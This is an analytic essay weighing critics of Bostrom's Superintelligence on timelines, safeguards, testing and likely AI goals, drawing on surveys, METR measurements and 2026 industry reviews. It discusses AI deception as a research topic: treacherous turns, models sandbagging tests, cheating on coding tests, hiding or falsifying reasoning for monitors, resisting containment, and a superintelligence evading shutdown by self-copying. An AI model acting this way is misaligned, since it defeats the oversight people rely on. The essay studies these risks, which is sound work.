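In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, Häggström (2026) suspects that sceptics are changing the standard AI must meet to count as creative. Less than a week after the news about the Riemann hypothesis, a colleague told him that AI would be creative only if it could come up with a question of the same stature. Häggström answered that a question takes years to acquire such prestige, and that the best models have been doing independent research-level mathematics for less than a year.

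This complaint is unfair to Deutsch, who accepted Altman's test a year before these proofs and had said since 2012 that an AGI must create explanations. One part of his test is weak, though, because a language model trained on thousands of scientists' accounts of their work could probably give a plausible reason for choosing a problem, whether or not the reason was true.

If the systems that produced these proofs are creative, Deutsch was wrong that training a program to meet an objective could never produce creativity. On his view, they would also be persons, whom companies own and train with rewards, and his warning about a slave revolt would already apply to them.

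If they are not creative, then machines have solved problems without creativity that defeated the best human explainers for decades. That would make it much harder to rely on human ingenuity as a defence against such machines. Deutsch could still say that mathematics is a special case, because a computer can check every step of a proof and nobody is trying to make the proof fail. A machine that tried to take over a country could not check every step of its plan in this way, and people would be trying to stop it.

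## Whether there is time, and whether ordinary safeguards suffice

In his 2015 essay, Pinker argued that people had plenty of time to prepare for dangerous machines. He called progress in AI "hype-defyingly slow" and said that many of its advertised advances had "shallow roots". He wrote that human-level AI was still 15 to 25 years away, "just as it always has been". In the meantime, he argued, engineers would add safeguards, using the same common sense they bring to food processors, table saws, space heaters and cars.

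Pinker's claims about speed and safeguards depend on each other. Slow progress would make machines safe only if engineers used the time well, and they can't learn from one version of a machine before building the next if the versions come too fast. Pinker recognised this, writing that people who fear a machine will endanger humans assume that AI will arrive "faster than we can design fail-safe precautions".

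Together, the two claims make a proper objection to Misspecification, Bostrom's claim that a safe goal is hard to state and hard to instil. Pinker suggests finding such a goal by building many weak versions of a machine and fixing whatever goes wrong. Bostrom's answer is Late detection. If a machine's faults appear only once it is strong, trial and error on weak versions will miss them. Pinker's essay doesn't discuss this answer.

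Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, made the best-known version of the objection that there is plenty of time. *Superintelligence FAQ*, an online introduction to the subject, quotes him comparing concern about AI risk to "worrying about overpopulation on Mars". The comparison works if the problem would grow slowly and in plain view. Settlers on Mars could notice that food was running short and stop inviting people, even if nobody had studied the problem decades earlier. But Bostrom describes a problem that might stay hidden until it was too late to fix, so Ng's comparison assumes that Bostrom is wrong.

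Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba, regards AI as a tool and not a threat. In a 2015 essay that MIRI excerpted, he argued that people mistake performance for competence. A program may label a photograph as a baby with a stuffed toy, just as a person would, but it lacks most of the knowledge that person would have. Brooks compared fears of runaway AI to seeing more efficient car engines and concluding that "warp drives are just around the corner".

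He was right about the programs of 2015. But he also wrote that nobody knew how hard the remaining research would be or how long it would take, and many researchers had been wrongly sure that backpropagation, the method behind deep learning, had no future. This is a reason to be unsure about both early and late dates, but it doesn't justify his statement that the fears were "not even remotely well grounded". Calling AI a tool doesn't settle much either, since, as Chalmers told Dennett, companies have strong incentives to let their tools act alone.

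### Etzioni's survey

In March 2016 Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, had the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) send an anonymous survey to 193 of its fellows, researchers it had honoured for long and important contributions. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, it gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field" and asked a single question, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty fellows (41%) replied.

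| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the results that September in MIT Technology Review. The headline was that experts don't think superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity. He described 25 years as "beyond the foreseeable horizon". On that reading, 92.5% of the fellows saw nothing to worry about in the foreseeable future.

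Allan Dafoe and Russell replied in the same magazine that Etzioni hadn't asked anyone about a threat. Bostrom had asked the 100 most-cited AI researchers, and more than half of those who responded saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be "on balance bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey, and he objected to Etzioni taking this to mean he wasn't worried. He and Dafoe pointed out that the same results could have been reported under the headline "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable". They also repeated Bostrom's statement that his argument does not depend on a breakthrough being near.

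Their figure about bad outcomes is weaker evidence than it seems, because "on balance bad" includes many outcomes short of catastrophe. But they were right that the two surveys give consistent dates. Muehlhauser, writing for MIRI, reported that the most-cited researchers' median answers were a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2024, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2070. Someone with those views would have told Etzioni "more than 25 years", because the 50% date was 34 years away, even though they also saw a 10% chance of human-level AI within eight years. Etzioni asked for a single date, so his 0% for the next decade doesn't show how likely the fellows thought an early arrival was.

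The surveys Bostrom conducted with Vincent Müller also had faults. The largest of their four groups, 72 people at a conference on artificial general intelligence, tended to expect such intelligence sooner than the others did. That group also had a response rate of 64%, against 31% overall, so the combined results probably lean towards earlier dates. Bostrom thought the experts' medians gave too little weight to later dates, and Muehlhauser agreed.

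Bostrom's prose is partly to blame for the misunderstanding. BioEdge, a bioethics news site, introduced Etzioni's survey with Bostrom's comparison of humanity to children playing with a bomb, who can hear "a faint ticking sound" if they hold it to their ear. Readers could easily mistake the ticking for a forecast, although Bostrom says in the same passage that we have "little idea when the detonation will occur".

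Etzioni responded in November 2016. He apologised for a personal remark about Bostrom in his article, agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, and said his main point was that scientists should use data to assess the risk of AI. He didn't explain how data about when superintelligence might arrive could show whether it would be dangerous.

### When waiting makes sense

People can reasonably put off work on a distant danger if the work will take much less time than the danger will take to arrive. Pinker compared the fear of AI to the fear of the Y2K bug, the fault that made some computers misread the year 2000. The bug had a known deadline and a known repair, so a company could work out how late it could safely start. It also did little harm, partly because programmers spent years fixing it.

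Muehlhauser and Bostrom expected human-level AI to come late, but they wrote for the World Economic Forum that making it safe would probably take "several decades of research and coordination". Muehlhauser thought this would be harder than managing climate change, and noted that thousands of researchers and policymakers were working on that and only a handful on advanced AI. If he was right about the difficulty, there was reason to start at once even if human-level AI would not arrive until the second half of the century.

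The chance that human-level AI would arrive before a solution was ready depends heavily on how long the solution takes. The table shows this chance as it looked in 2014, based on the medians from Bostrom's survey. It assumes that the probability of human-level AI rises evenly between the dates the researchers gave.

| Time the solution needs | Work starts in 2014 | Work starts in 2034 |
|---|---|---|
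| 5 years | 5% | 33% |
| 15 years | 18% | 48% |
| 30 years | 41% | 78% |

Waiting twenty years looks bad in every row of the table, but the table leaves out two points in Ng's favour. First, early work may be wasted, because nobody knows what the machines will be like. Much of the discussion in 2014, for example, concerned goals that programmers would write down, whereas engineers now mostly train models on examples. Second, people could wait for a warning instead of a fixed date. If the solution takes five years and a reliable warning comes ten years ahead, they lose nothing by waiting for it.

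In a later article, which the forum post *new article from oren etzioni* summarises, Etzioni suggested some warning signs and compared them to canaries in a coal mine. They were machines that formulate their own learning problems, fully self-driving cars, AI doctors and success in limited versions of the Turing test, such as working out what a pronoun refers to. He thought it would be too late once a machine passed the full Turing test. This is a better argument for waiting than his survey, because it includes signs of when to stop waiting. The post adds that society would have to solve smaller safety problems before it could use driverless cars and AI doctors, though those solutions might not carry over to general AI.

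A warning helps only if it comes early enough and someone acts on it. If Muehlhauser's problem takes thirty years to solve, the warning has to come thirty years before an intelligence explosion. Language models have learned to resolve ambiguous pronouns, and driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, but neither development persuaded AI companies to stop and work on safety first.

### The forecasts and the record

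Researchers' forecasts for human-level AI stayed distant for some years and then moved sharply earlier. In 2016 Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts asked 1,634 authors from major AI conferences and got 352 replies. According to the blog Slate Star Codex, this was a better cross-section of the field than Bostrom's survey. The respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by about 2061. When the team repeated the survey in October 2023 with 2,778 respondents, the combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

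These are still the opinions of people who chose to answer. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained that the team had left out conferences on AI and ethics. She was invited to take part but didn't respond, because she doesn't usually answer emails from strangers asking her to do more work.

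METR measures what models can do instead of asking for opinions. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025, and found that it was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year and would reach nearly seven working weeks by November 2027.

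The growth rate of the time horizons is more certain than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty about how long people need for each task, and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. If the human times were consistently wrong, the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 either way, so the 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which might change the doubling time too.

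Most of METR's tasks have checkable answers. When its staff asked models to design new tests of AI, they considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks drawn from the research group Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts based on METR's chart with figures OpenAI and Google had published on their internal use of AI. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the forecasts were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times for Google.

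A 33-fold gap is only about five doublings. If horizons on real work doubled as fast as METR's, they would reach METR's current level in a year and a half. Naam says they are growing more slowly, so the gap is widening.

Pinker's 2019 claims about AI's limits have held up only in part. He wrote that AI succeeded only where "no stepwise, hierarchical, or abstract reasoning is necessary", which is no longer true, since an AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis. But he also said that AI succeeded where the measure of success was "immediate and precise", and models are still weakest where success is hard to measure.

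In 2015 Pinker thought we would probably never see "the sustained technological and economic motivation" needed to build a machine that surpassed the human mind. He was plainly wrong about the economic motivation. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) cites a report that annual funding for generative AI had grown nearly eightfold since 2022, to $25.2 billion. Companies have kept investing.

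Some forecasters now think there is very little time. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that unless people deliberately slow down, a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, meaning AI so good at research that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than lose the AI. They moved their forecasts earlier after METR estimated that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, so the new date depends on a rather uncertain estimate.

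Nobody had built a superintelligence by late 2026. According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, even the leading companies' internal models did not yet far surpass people in virtually every field. So Etzioni's fellows were right about the first ten years of their forecast. If Lifland and his colleagues are even roughly right about the next few, most of the fellows were wrong about the rest, and so were Muehlhauser and Bostrom. That mistake would weaken Pinker's argument more than theirs, because his depends on there being enough time. It would also leave too little time before superintelligence arrived for the decades of research Muehlhauser and Bostrom wanted.

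### Learning from accidents

Pinker's case for safeguards could hold even if AI progressed faster, provided engineers worked fast enough. His 2019 chapter supports it with the history of accidents. At the start of the twentieth century, Western societies tolerated very high rates of accidental death in factories, homes and transport. As they came to value life more, governments and engineers studied the statistics and introduced many regulations and design changes. Death rates from these accidents have fallen by more than 95% from their peaks, and often by 99%. Pinker complains that people who fear AI write as if none of this had happened, and as if engineers would suddenly give untested machines control of the physical world.

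This is strong evidence that modern societies can make dangerous technology safe. But they did it by counting deaths, which works only when accidents are frequent and small. As a statistical rule of thumb, after *n* trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident only that the chance of failure is below about 3/*n*. Thirty generations of AI without a catastrophe would still allow a chance of up to about 10% per generation. Lowering that limit to one in a thousand would take 3,000 generations. This also assumes that each generation is as dangerous as the last, whereas Bostrom expects the danger to come from later, stronger ones.

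Pinker could answer that engineers also learn from near misses. AI has produced plenty of these, such as the cheating on coding tests described earlier, which engineers can study and use to change the training. Such lessons help prevent a catastrophe only if the small failures have the same causes as the large one and remain visible. If engineers penalise the cheating they catch, a model may learn to stop cheating, or it may learn to cheat where they don't look.

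Table saws, one of Pinker's examples from 2015, also show how slowly a known safeguard can spread. In 1999 an American inventor built a saw with a brake that stops the blade within milliseconds of touching skin. The big manufacturers declined to license it, and he started a company to sell it himself. Someone who buys a cheaper saw without the brake mostly endangers his own fingers, but a developer who skips a safeguard on a superintelligence could endanger everyone.

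Swoboda and colleagues examine the related argument that AI could threaten humanity only through familiar human failings such as recklessness and malice. If so, people could prevent the worst by curbing those failings, without studying superintelligence. They accept that this would remove many serious risks, but reply that people may have to study the extreme scenarios to find out which failings matter. For example, a rule against running a model unsupervised seems worthwhile only to someone who has considered what the model might do.

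### "Don't build one"

Pinker's shortest answer to Bostrom concerns an imaginary Doomsday Computer, a malicious machine that nobody can switch off or tamper with and that has power over everything. His advice is "Don't build one." This does not fully answer Bostrom, because the researchers in Bostrom's stories never intend to build such a machine. They think they are building a useful one, and they have test results that suggest they are right.

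The policy is more sensible than it sounds. Swoboda and colleagues observe that the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter, which asked AI laboratories to pause for six months, applied much the same principle. But the policy works only if everyone who could build the machine follows it. If there are ten developers and each independently has a 95% chance of holding back, the chance that all ten do is about 60%.

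Holding back can also put an organisation at a disadvantage. In another of the 2015 essays that MIRI collected, the AI researcher Joscha Bach predicted that every large corporation and government would be "forced to build and use" generally intelligent machines or face extinction as an organisation. This was too strong, since most organisations can buy access to someone else's AI, but it is closer to the truth for the few companies competing to build the best models. No leading laboratory joined the pause in 2023, and Swoboda and colleagues doubt that companies which would not stop then will do so when more money is at stake.

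Pinker also argues that an AI bent on power would be "an impotent brain in a vat" without human cooperation, because somebody would have to build its processors, power supply and robots. Swoboda and colleagues treat this as part of a broader argument that people could still step in at several checkpoints. People can decide whether to build a superintelligence, give it control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, give it access to weapons, or switch it off. Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, relied on the last of these in 2016 when he asked, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?"

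Swoboda and colleagues think that checkpoints offer little protection once a superintelligence exists, because it could earn money on financial markets, persuade or impersonate people, break into computer systems, and copy itself to many places before anyone tried to switch it off. They infer most of these abilities from Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, so their reply won't persuade a critic who doubts that intelligence brings so much power. The critic could add that a machine can't create a chip factory through persuasion alone, and that factories take years to build.

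But Pinker makes human cooperation sound harder to get than it is. A machine can gain control through customers who pay for its convenience, even if none of them are trying to give it control. Swoboda and colleagues note that after the 2023 letter, developers gave their models internet access because it made the models more useful.

The neuroscientist Blake Richards and his co-authors made a better version of Pinker's point in 2023. They argued that a superintelligence would want to preserve humanity for as long as it needed people to run its power stations and make its chips, just as people need the plants that produce oxygen. This is probably right, and it would give people time. But a machine that depends on people has a reason to behave well whatever its goals are, so its good behaviour during those years would be poor evidence of what it would do once robots could run the power stations.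 Bostrom's treacherous turn describes the same problem for a machine tested in a sandbox.

Swoboda and colleagues see more promise in the checkpoint before anyone builds a superintelligence, but it requires developers to recognise what they are about to build and agree to stop. Models have shown abilities their makers did not predict, and methods for looking inside them can give plausible but misleading explanations. Experts would therefore probably disagree about whether a given model was dangerous, and a company that wanted to continue could choose the experts who agreed with it.

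In 2015, Dietterich proposed a more practical place to intervene. He described four steps to an intelligence explosion and thought only the last was dangerous, when machines give autonomy and resources to the machines they design. He wanted people to limit those resources, and said this was easy in practice because engineers do it every day when they test new devices. Unlike "Don't build one", his proposal doesn't require anyone to give up the technology, but it works only if the system can't get around the limits.

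### Safeguards in 2026

AI companies now do much of what Pinker said engineers would do. They test models before release, publish reports on the risks and sometimes invite outsiders to check them. METR published one such check in October 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic had concluded that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misaligned goals. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

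That is reassuring about the models of July 2026 but much less so about later ones. If people are safe only because machines are weak, they become less safe as machines improve, and METR's own measurements show how quickly machines are improving. The reviewers also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Bostrom's Late detection premise concerns the same weakness, but the reviewers were judging one company's evidence and did not find a machine that was biding its time.

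The terms of the review were also far from the safety culture Pinker admires. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could veto publication. It didn't veto or remove anything, but air-crash investigators don't need the airline's permission to publish.

For a second review, in November, Anthropic gave METR much more private information. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low. But it thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Warning signs such as Etzioni's canaries are less useful if experts can't agree on whether they have appeared.

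Later that month, more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills, a reporter at Axios, that many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be released safely. They also said these models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models, which is roughly what Pinker advised about the Doomsday Computer. People who talk to reporters about a danger are probably more worried than their colleagues, so it is hard to know how common these views are.

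The companies' behaviour gives Pinker some support, because engineers noticed a problem before selling the product, as he expected them to. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had already delayed the early training of one recent model to improve security.

However, Mills's sources also said that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. If so, late detection is no longer only hypothetical, and Dietterich's limits on resources are harder to enforce than he supposed. Some employees feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety, which is the competitive pressure Swoboda and colleagues describe.

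Pinker wrote in 2019 that AI, like any other technology, is "tested before it is implemented". Testing a table saw endangers hardly anyone, but Mills attributes some of the AI industry's most shocking safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, to unreleased models. An Anthropic spokesperson told her, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Testing therefore needs its own safeguards, which engineers have to put in place before they know what the model can do.

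## Reviewers who took the book premise by premise

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, trusted engineers' common sense about as much as Pinker did, but he criticized particular passages of *Superintelligence*. In his review, *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (Davis, 2014), he called the opening chapters on the routes to superintelligence the best survey of the subject he had seen, but he found serious flaws in the rest. Rob Bensinger, who replied in MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* (2015), considered the review one of the more substantive critiques available.

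### Does more intelligence bring more power?

Bostrom observes that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans enormous power over the physical world, and he expects a further gain in intelligence to matter at least as much. Davis replied that a much larger increase had come earlier, in the animals humans evolved from, and had brought no such power. Bostrom thinks the relation of a superintelligence to people would be like that of people to mice. Davis asked, "what if it is like the relation of an elephant to a mouse?" Elephants have far larger brains than mice but no control over what mice do.

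This is an objection to Advantage, and it works against anyone who infers power directly from brain size. But the same history would also fit a threshold effect. Perhaps bigger brains brought little power until they could support language and accumulated knowledge, and a great deal after that. Nobody knows whether there is another threshold above the human level.

Bensinger pointed out that the advantages Bostrom lists are unlike those of elephants. Transistors switch more than a million times faster than neurons fire, and people can copy and edit software. Evolution would have had trouble producing these advantages, so we can infer little from their absence in nature. Davis had dismissed speed because a slow machine can do whatever a fast one does, given enough time. Bensinger answered that the time saved is what would make the fast machine dangerous. He conceded that a machine that needed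 a new particle accelerator to make a discovery would have to wait for someone to build it, and would be easier to monitor.

Bensinger also complained that Davis had exaggerated Bostrom's claims by saying that Bostrom believed in "virtual omnipotence". Humans have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees without being omnipotent. The correction is fair, but it leaves open how large a lead in intelligence a machine would need to overpower everyone else, and neither Bensinger nor Davis had a way to measure that.

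### One word for many abilities

Davis objected that Bostrom treats intelligence as a single quantity in his equations, and that his prediction of a rapid take-off depends on this simplification. Bensinger replied that Bostrom had offered the equations only as illustrations and had suggested describing a mind's abilities along many dimensions. Bostrom had also written that if we learned a future AI had an IQ of 6,455, we would have no idea what it could do.

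Bensinger preferred Chalmers's 2010 version of the argument, which doesn't rely on a general quantity called intelligence. If people can build a system that programs better than they do, it may build a still better one, and other reasoning abilities may improve along with programming. The disagreement is then about how closely those other abilities are linked to programming. If programming ability doubles ten times and each doubling also makes the system 20% more persuasive, it ends up about six times as persuasive as before, but if each doubling adds only 2%, the total gain is 22%. Bostrom needs something closer to the first case, and Davis's objection is still a reason to expect the second.

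Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher, complained in 2016 that Bostrom never defines intelligence. Lawrence defines it as the use of information to make decisions that save energy in pursuit of a given task. He compared intelligence with precision in engineering. Machine tools have long been more precise than human hands, and people use them to make better machine tools, but physics limits how precise they can become. He thought intelligence would reach a similar limit because predictions go wrong as small errors grow. If the error in a weather forecast doubles every day, measuring today's weather a thousand times more accurately gives only ten more days of useful forecasts.

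Lawrence's argument is a good reason to distrust stories in which a machine foresees everything, but a weak reason to doubt that machines could far surpass people. Human forecasters face the same limit, and Lawrence himself expected it to be far above human intelligence.

Lawrence's more original argument is that if emotional intelligence results from people's limited ability to communicate, a machine without that limit might be unable to match it. By his rough estimate, a brain performs about 10<sup>13</sup> operations for every bit of information a person can communicate, while a computer performs about ten. People therefore think far more than they can say, and have to guess what others leave unsaid. But a machine could acquire an ability by a different route than evolution did. Language models, for example, have learned a good deal about what people leave unsaid from training on their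 writing.

Yorick Wilks, who worked for much of his career on natural language processing, went further. In *Will There Be Superintelligence and Would It Hate Us?* (Wilks, 2017), he called superintelligence an "unsubstantiated hypothesis". He gave more detailed reasons in a lecture, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019). Bostrom distinguishes minds that are faster than ours, minds that combine many smaller minds, and minds of higher quality, and says that any of these could eventually develop the technology for the others. Wilks saw no reason to expect this, since faster processors had not by themselves made AI better. But Bostrom was writing about fast minds rather than fast processors, and a fast mind could spend its time studying how to build a better one.

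Wilks was an expert who worked through the book in detail, but he missed two of its main points. He asked why a superintelligence would keep its goals fixed when people change theirs, and wrote of Bostrom, "He does not tell us." Bostrom answers this in his discussion of goal preservation, and he had already published the argument in 2012. Several philosophers later disputed that argument, but Wilks did not address it. Wilks also said that Bostrom never explains why a machine's values would be hostile to people. Bostrom's argument does not require hostility, and his paperclip maximiser isn't hostile to anyone.

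### Learning ethics from the dead

Davis's most interesting objection is to Misspecification. Bostrom stresses how hard it would be to define moral terms in a programming language, and compares the task to computer vision, where programmers can't write down what they effortlessly see. Davis replied that Bostrom assumes AI researchers will solve vision. He thought understanding ordinary human ethics was "one of the easier problems facing AI", and that a machine clever enough to manipulate people would need to know what they consider moral.

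Davis proposed a minimum standard. Engineers would choose a group of admirable dead people whose biographies the AI had read, and tell it not to do anything that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. The people must be dead so that the AI can't change their preferences. Davis thought a machine that obeyed this standard would not exterminate or enslave us, though he did not think the standard would settle everyday moral questions.

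Bensinger answered that an AI could understand morality without adopting it, the same reply that Bostrom's defenders made to Pinker. He also answered the comparison with vision, arguing that engineers could build a blind AI and let it solve vision for them because they can easily check whether a program recognises objects. Answers about ethics are harder to check, so engineers would need to trust the AI already. He applied this to an instruction to do what Gandhi would want. If engineers write the instruction before the AI understands much, they have to define "Gandhi" and "preference" in code. If they wait until it understands, they need it to be safe in the meantime.

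Language models fall between Bensinger's two cases. A model can already predict what Gandhi would have thought of poisoning a reservoir, and engineers can use those predictions to train it while it is still too weak to resist. Davis was therefore largely right that an understanding of ethics would come with other abilities. It is harder to tell whether training makes a model follow the judgements of admirable people or only give answers that its graders mistake for those judgements.

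Much also depends on who is in the group. Davis wrote that he would feel safer with a superintelligence guided by the morality of 1700 than with one that worked out ethics for itself. Many people whom their contemporaries admired in 1700 accepted slavery, so a group of them might not object to the machine enslaving someone. But Davis had a serious reason for this preference. A machine searching for moral truth might conclude, like the King of Brobdingnag in *Gulliver's Travels*, that humans are "odious vermin". Davis thought people would be entitled to resist such a machine, however wise its decision.

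He also proposed more conventional precautions. Every robot would contain a device, out of the robot's reach, that would cut the power or set off a small grenade on receiving a signal. This could stop a robot, but not software that had copied itself to another computer. He also said that nobody should write a program that thinks it has "a blank check" to spend the world's resources on proving the Riemann hypothesis, one of Bostrom's examples.

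### When good behaviour proves nothing

Danaher had noticed that Late detection protects Bostrom's argument from reassuring evidence. *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (Danaher, 2015) compares this with a debate about God. Some atheists argue that suffering that seems pointless probably is, and that a good God would not allow it. One example is the suffering of a deer caught in a forest fire with nobody there to see it. Sceptical theists reply that God may have reasons beyond human understanding, so we can't conclude that suffering is pointless just because it seems so. Bostrom similarly denies that we can conclude that a machine is safe just because it seems safe in tests.

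Critics of sceptical theism say it has unacceptable consequences. Someone who finds a bleeding child tied to a tree should obviously help, but a sceptical theist can't rule out that the child's suffering is necessary for some greater good. Danaher looked for similarly unacceptable consequences in Bostrom's position. Bostrom says an AI might deliberately fail difficult tests to hide its abilities. If so, Danaher wrote, IBM's question-answering program Watson or Google's self-driving car might already be doing this.

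Danaher thought we could either call this absurd and reject or revise Bostrom's idea of the treacherous turn, or take it seriously and stop AI research altogether. He didn't choose between them, but he pointed out that suspicion is easier to justify for AI than for God, because a believer takes the whole world as evidence of God's intentions, while engineers see a machine only under artificial conditions. He also said that legitimate concerns about AI could survive his criticism.

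We can avoid both of Danaher's conclusions if deception sometimes fails. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that a machine is dangerous. If a dangerous machine would pass every test, just as a safe one would, the chance is still 50% after any number of passes. But if a dangerous machine has a 10% chance of failing each test, it has about a 12% chance of passing twenty in a row. After twenty passes, the probability that the machine is dangerous falls to about 11%.

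Danaher's comparison therefore fully holds only for a perfect deceiver. Watson could not have been one, because its engineers knew how it searched its documents and nothing in it made long-term plans. However, the calculation assumes that the tests are independent, but a machine that recognises one test may well recognise the others.

In *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* (Goertzel, 2015), Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who was trying to build AGI, proposed experiments on AIs weaker than people to find out when treacherous turns occur and whether an AI's relationship with its makers affects them. Evaluators now run roughly this kind of experiment, including the staged shutdowns described earlier. They have caught models misbehaving, which is evidence against those models, but it is much harder to get evidence that a strong machine is safe.

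### Which goals are likely?

Goertzel agreed with Bostrom on more points than most critics did. He thought superintelligence was possible and would follow human-level AI fairly quickly. He also thought an AI free to modify itself would probably drift away from friendly goals. But he didn't think human extinction was the likely result.

He accepted that a superintelligence could in principle have almost any goal, but he wanted to know which goals very intelligent minds would be likely to have in practice. The laws of thermodynamics also allow your head to reassemble itself into a three-headed robotic chicken, he wrote, but nobody worries about it. He found a similar problem with Convergence, Bostrom's claim that certain instrumental goals would help with a "wide range" of final goals, because that could mean 90% of them or 0.01%. He also argued that people will design and teach the machines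 they build, so those machines will not be a random sample of possible minds.

Goertzel was right that Orthogonality gives no probabilities, but his reasons for optimism were weaker. He argued that in a contest between AIs, those willing to create successors unlike themselves would beat those attached to a fixed goal. If so, an AI attached to human welfare would lose for the same reason as one attached to paperclips. He also suggested that very advanced AIs might go somewhere undetectable and leave people alone, but he admitted we can't know this.

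Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Bostrom's own institute who thought work on AI safety was worthwhile, made the most thorough version of the objection about likely goals. He set out his doubts in a talk, *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (Garfinkel, 2018), and developed them in a long interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). He mentioned in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode* that the interview was about a year old when it was published.

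Garfinkel criticised the step from "most possible goals are harmful" to "the goals we instil will probably be harmful". Suppose that a household robot's safety depends on twenty yes-or-no settings, such as whether it may lie to visitors and whether it may lock its owner in. There are about a million combinations, and only one has every setting right. Someone who chose the settings by tossing a coin would almost certainly get a dangerous robot, but an engineer who gets each setting right 99% of the time has an 82% chance of getting them all right. The proportion of dangerous combinations is the same in both cases, so we can't work out from it how likely the engineer is to fail.

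| How people choose the settings | Chance that all 20 are right | Chance that all 1,000 are right |
|---|---|---|
| By tossing a coin | about 1 in a million | practically zero |
| Each is right 99% of the time | 82% | about 1 in 23,000 |
| Each is right 99.9% of the time | 98% | 37% |
| 99%, and tests catch 95% of mistakes | 99% | 61% |
| 99%, and tests catch half of mistakes | 90% | 0.7% |

The last column supports Bostrom's case. If safety depends on a thousand separate details of human values, even careful engineers will probably get some of them wrong. The outcome then depends heavily on testing, which is why his argument needs Late detection. But the table assumes that mistakes are independent. A robot will get many settings right or wrong together, according to how well it has learned what it means to harm someone.

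Engineers also set a modern AI's goals indirectly. They choose examples and a way of marking answers, and training finds some combination of settings that gets good marks. Suppose the marks depend on only fifteen of the twenty settings. Then 32 combinations get perfect marks, and only one of them is completely safe. If training were equally likely to find any of them, the robot would have about a 3% chance of being safe. If the safe combination is also the simplest and training favours simple ones, the chance could be much higher.

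Given Garfinkel's criticism, both optimists and pessimists therefore need evidence about what training tends to produce. Bostrom took a first step by comparing how hard different goals are to instil, remarking that a machine devoted to the digits of pi is probably easier to build than one that values human welfare. Gallow's calculations with random desires can't replace evidence about training.

### Vague concepts and sudden jumps

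Garfinkel also thought that the classic arguments relied too much on abstract concepts such as "optimization power", "general intelligence" and "goals", and on toy examples such as the paperclip maximiser. He granted that these have some force, but he didn't know how far to rely on them.

Ambiguity in the word "goal" can weaken an argument. The word can mean the score that engineers use to train a system, or the outcome that the trained system tries to bring about. Suppose engineers reward a robot for delivering coffee, and in every training session the customer sits by the window. The robot might learn to take coffee to the window, whoever is sitting there. So even if the engineers' score leaves out something important, it doesn't follow that the robot will pursue that score regardless of the consequences, because it may not pursue the score at all. This is only partly reassuring, since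 the robot could also learn the wrong goal from a perfect score.

Garfinkel objected to the order of events in the usual story of a sudden jump, in which one system rapidly becomes far more capable than everything else and people give it a goal only afterwards. He compared this to a factory owner finding a superintelligence on the doorstep with a slot for instructions. Lempel and colleagues call this picture "brain in a box". In machine learning as Garfinkel described it, engineers first specify a goal or some form of feedback, and the system becomes more capable as it learns.

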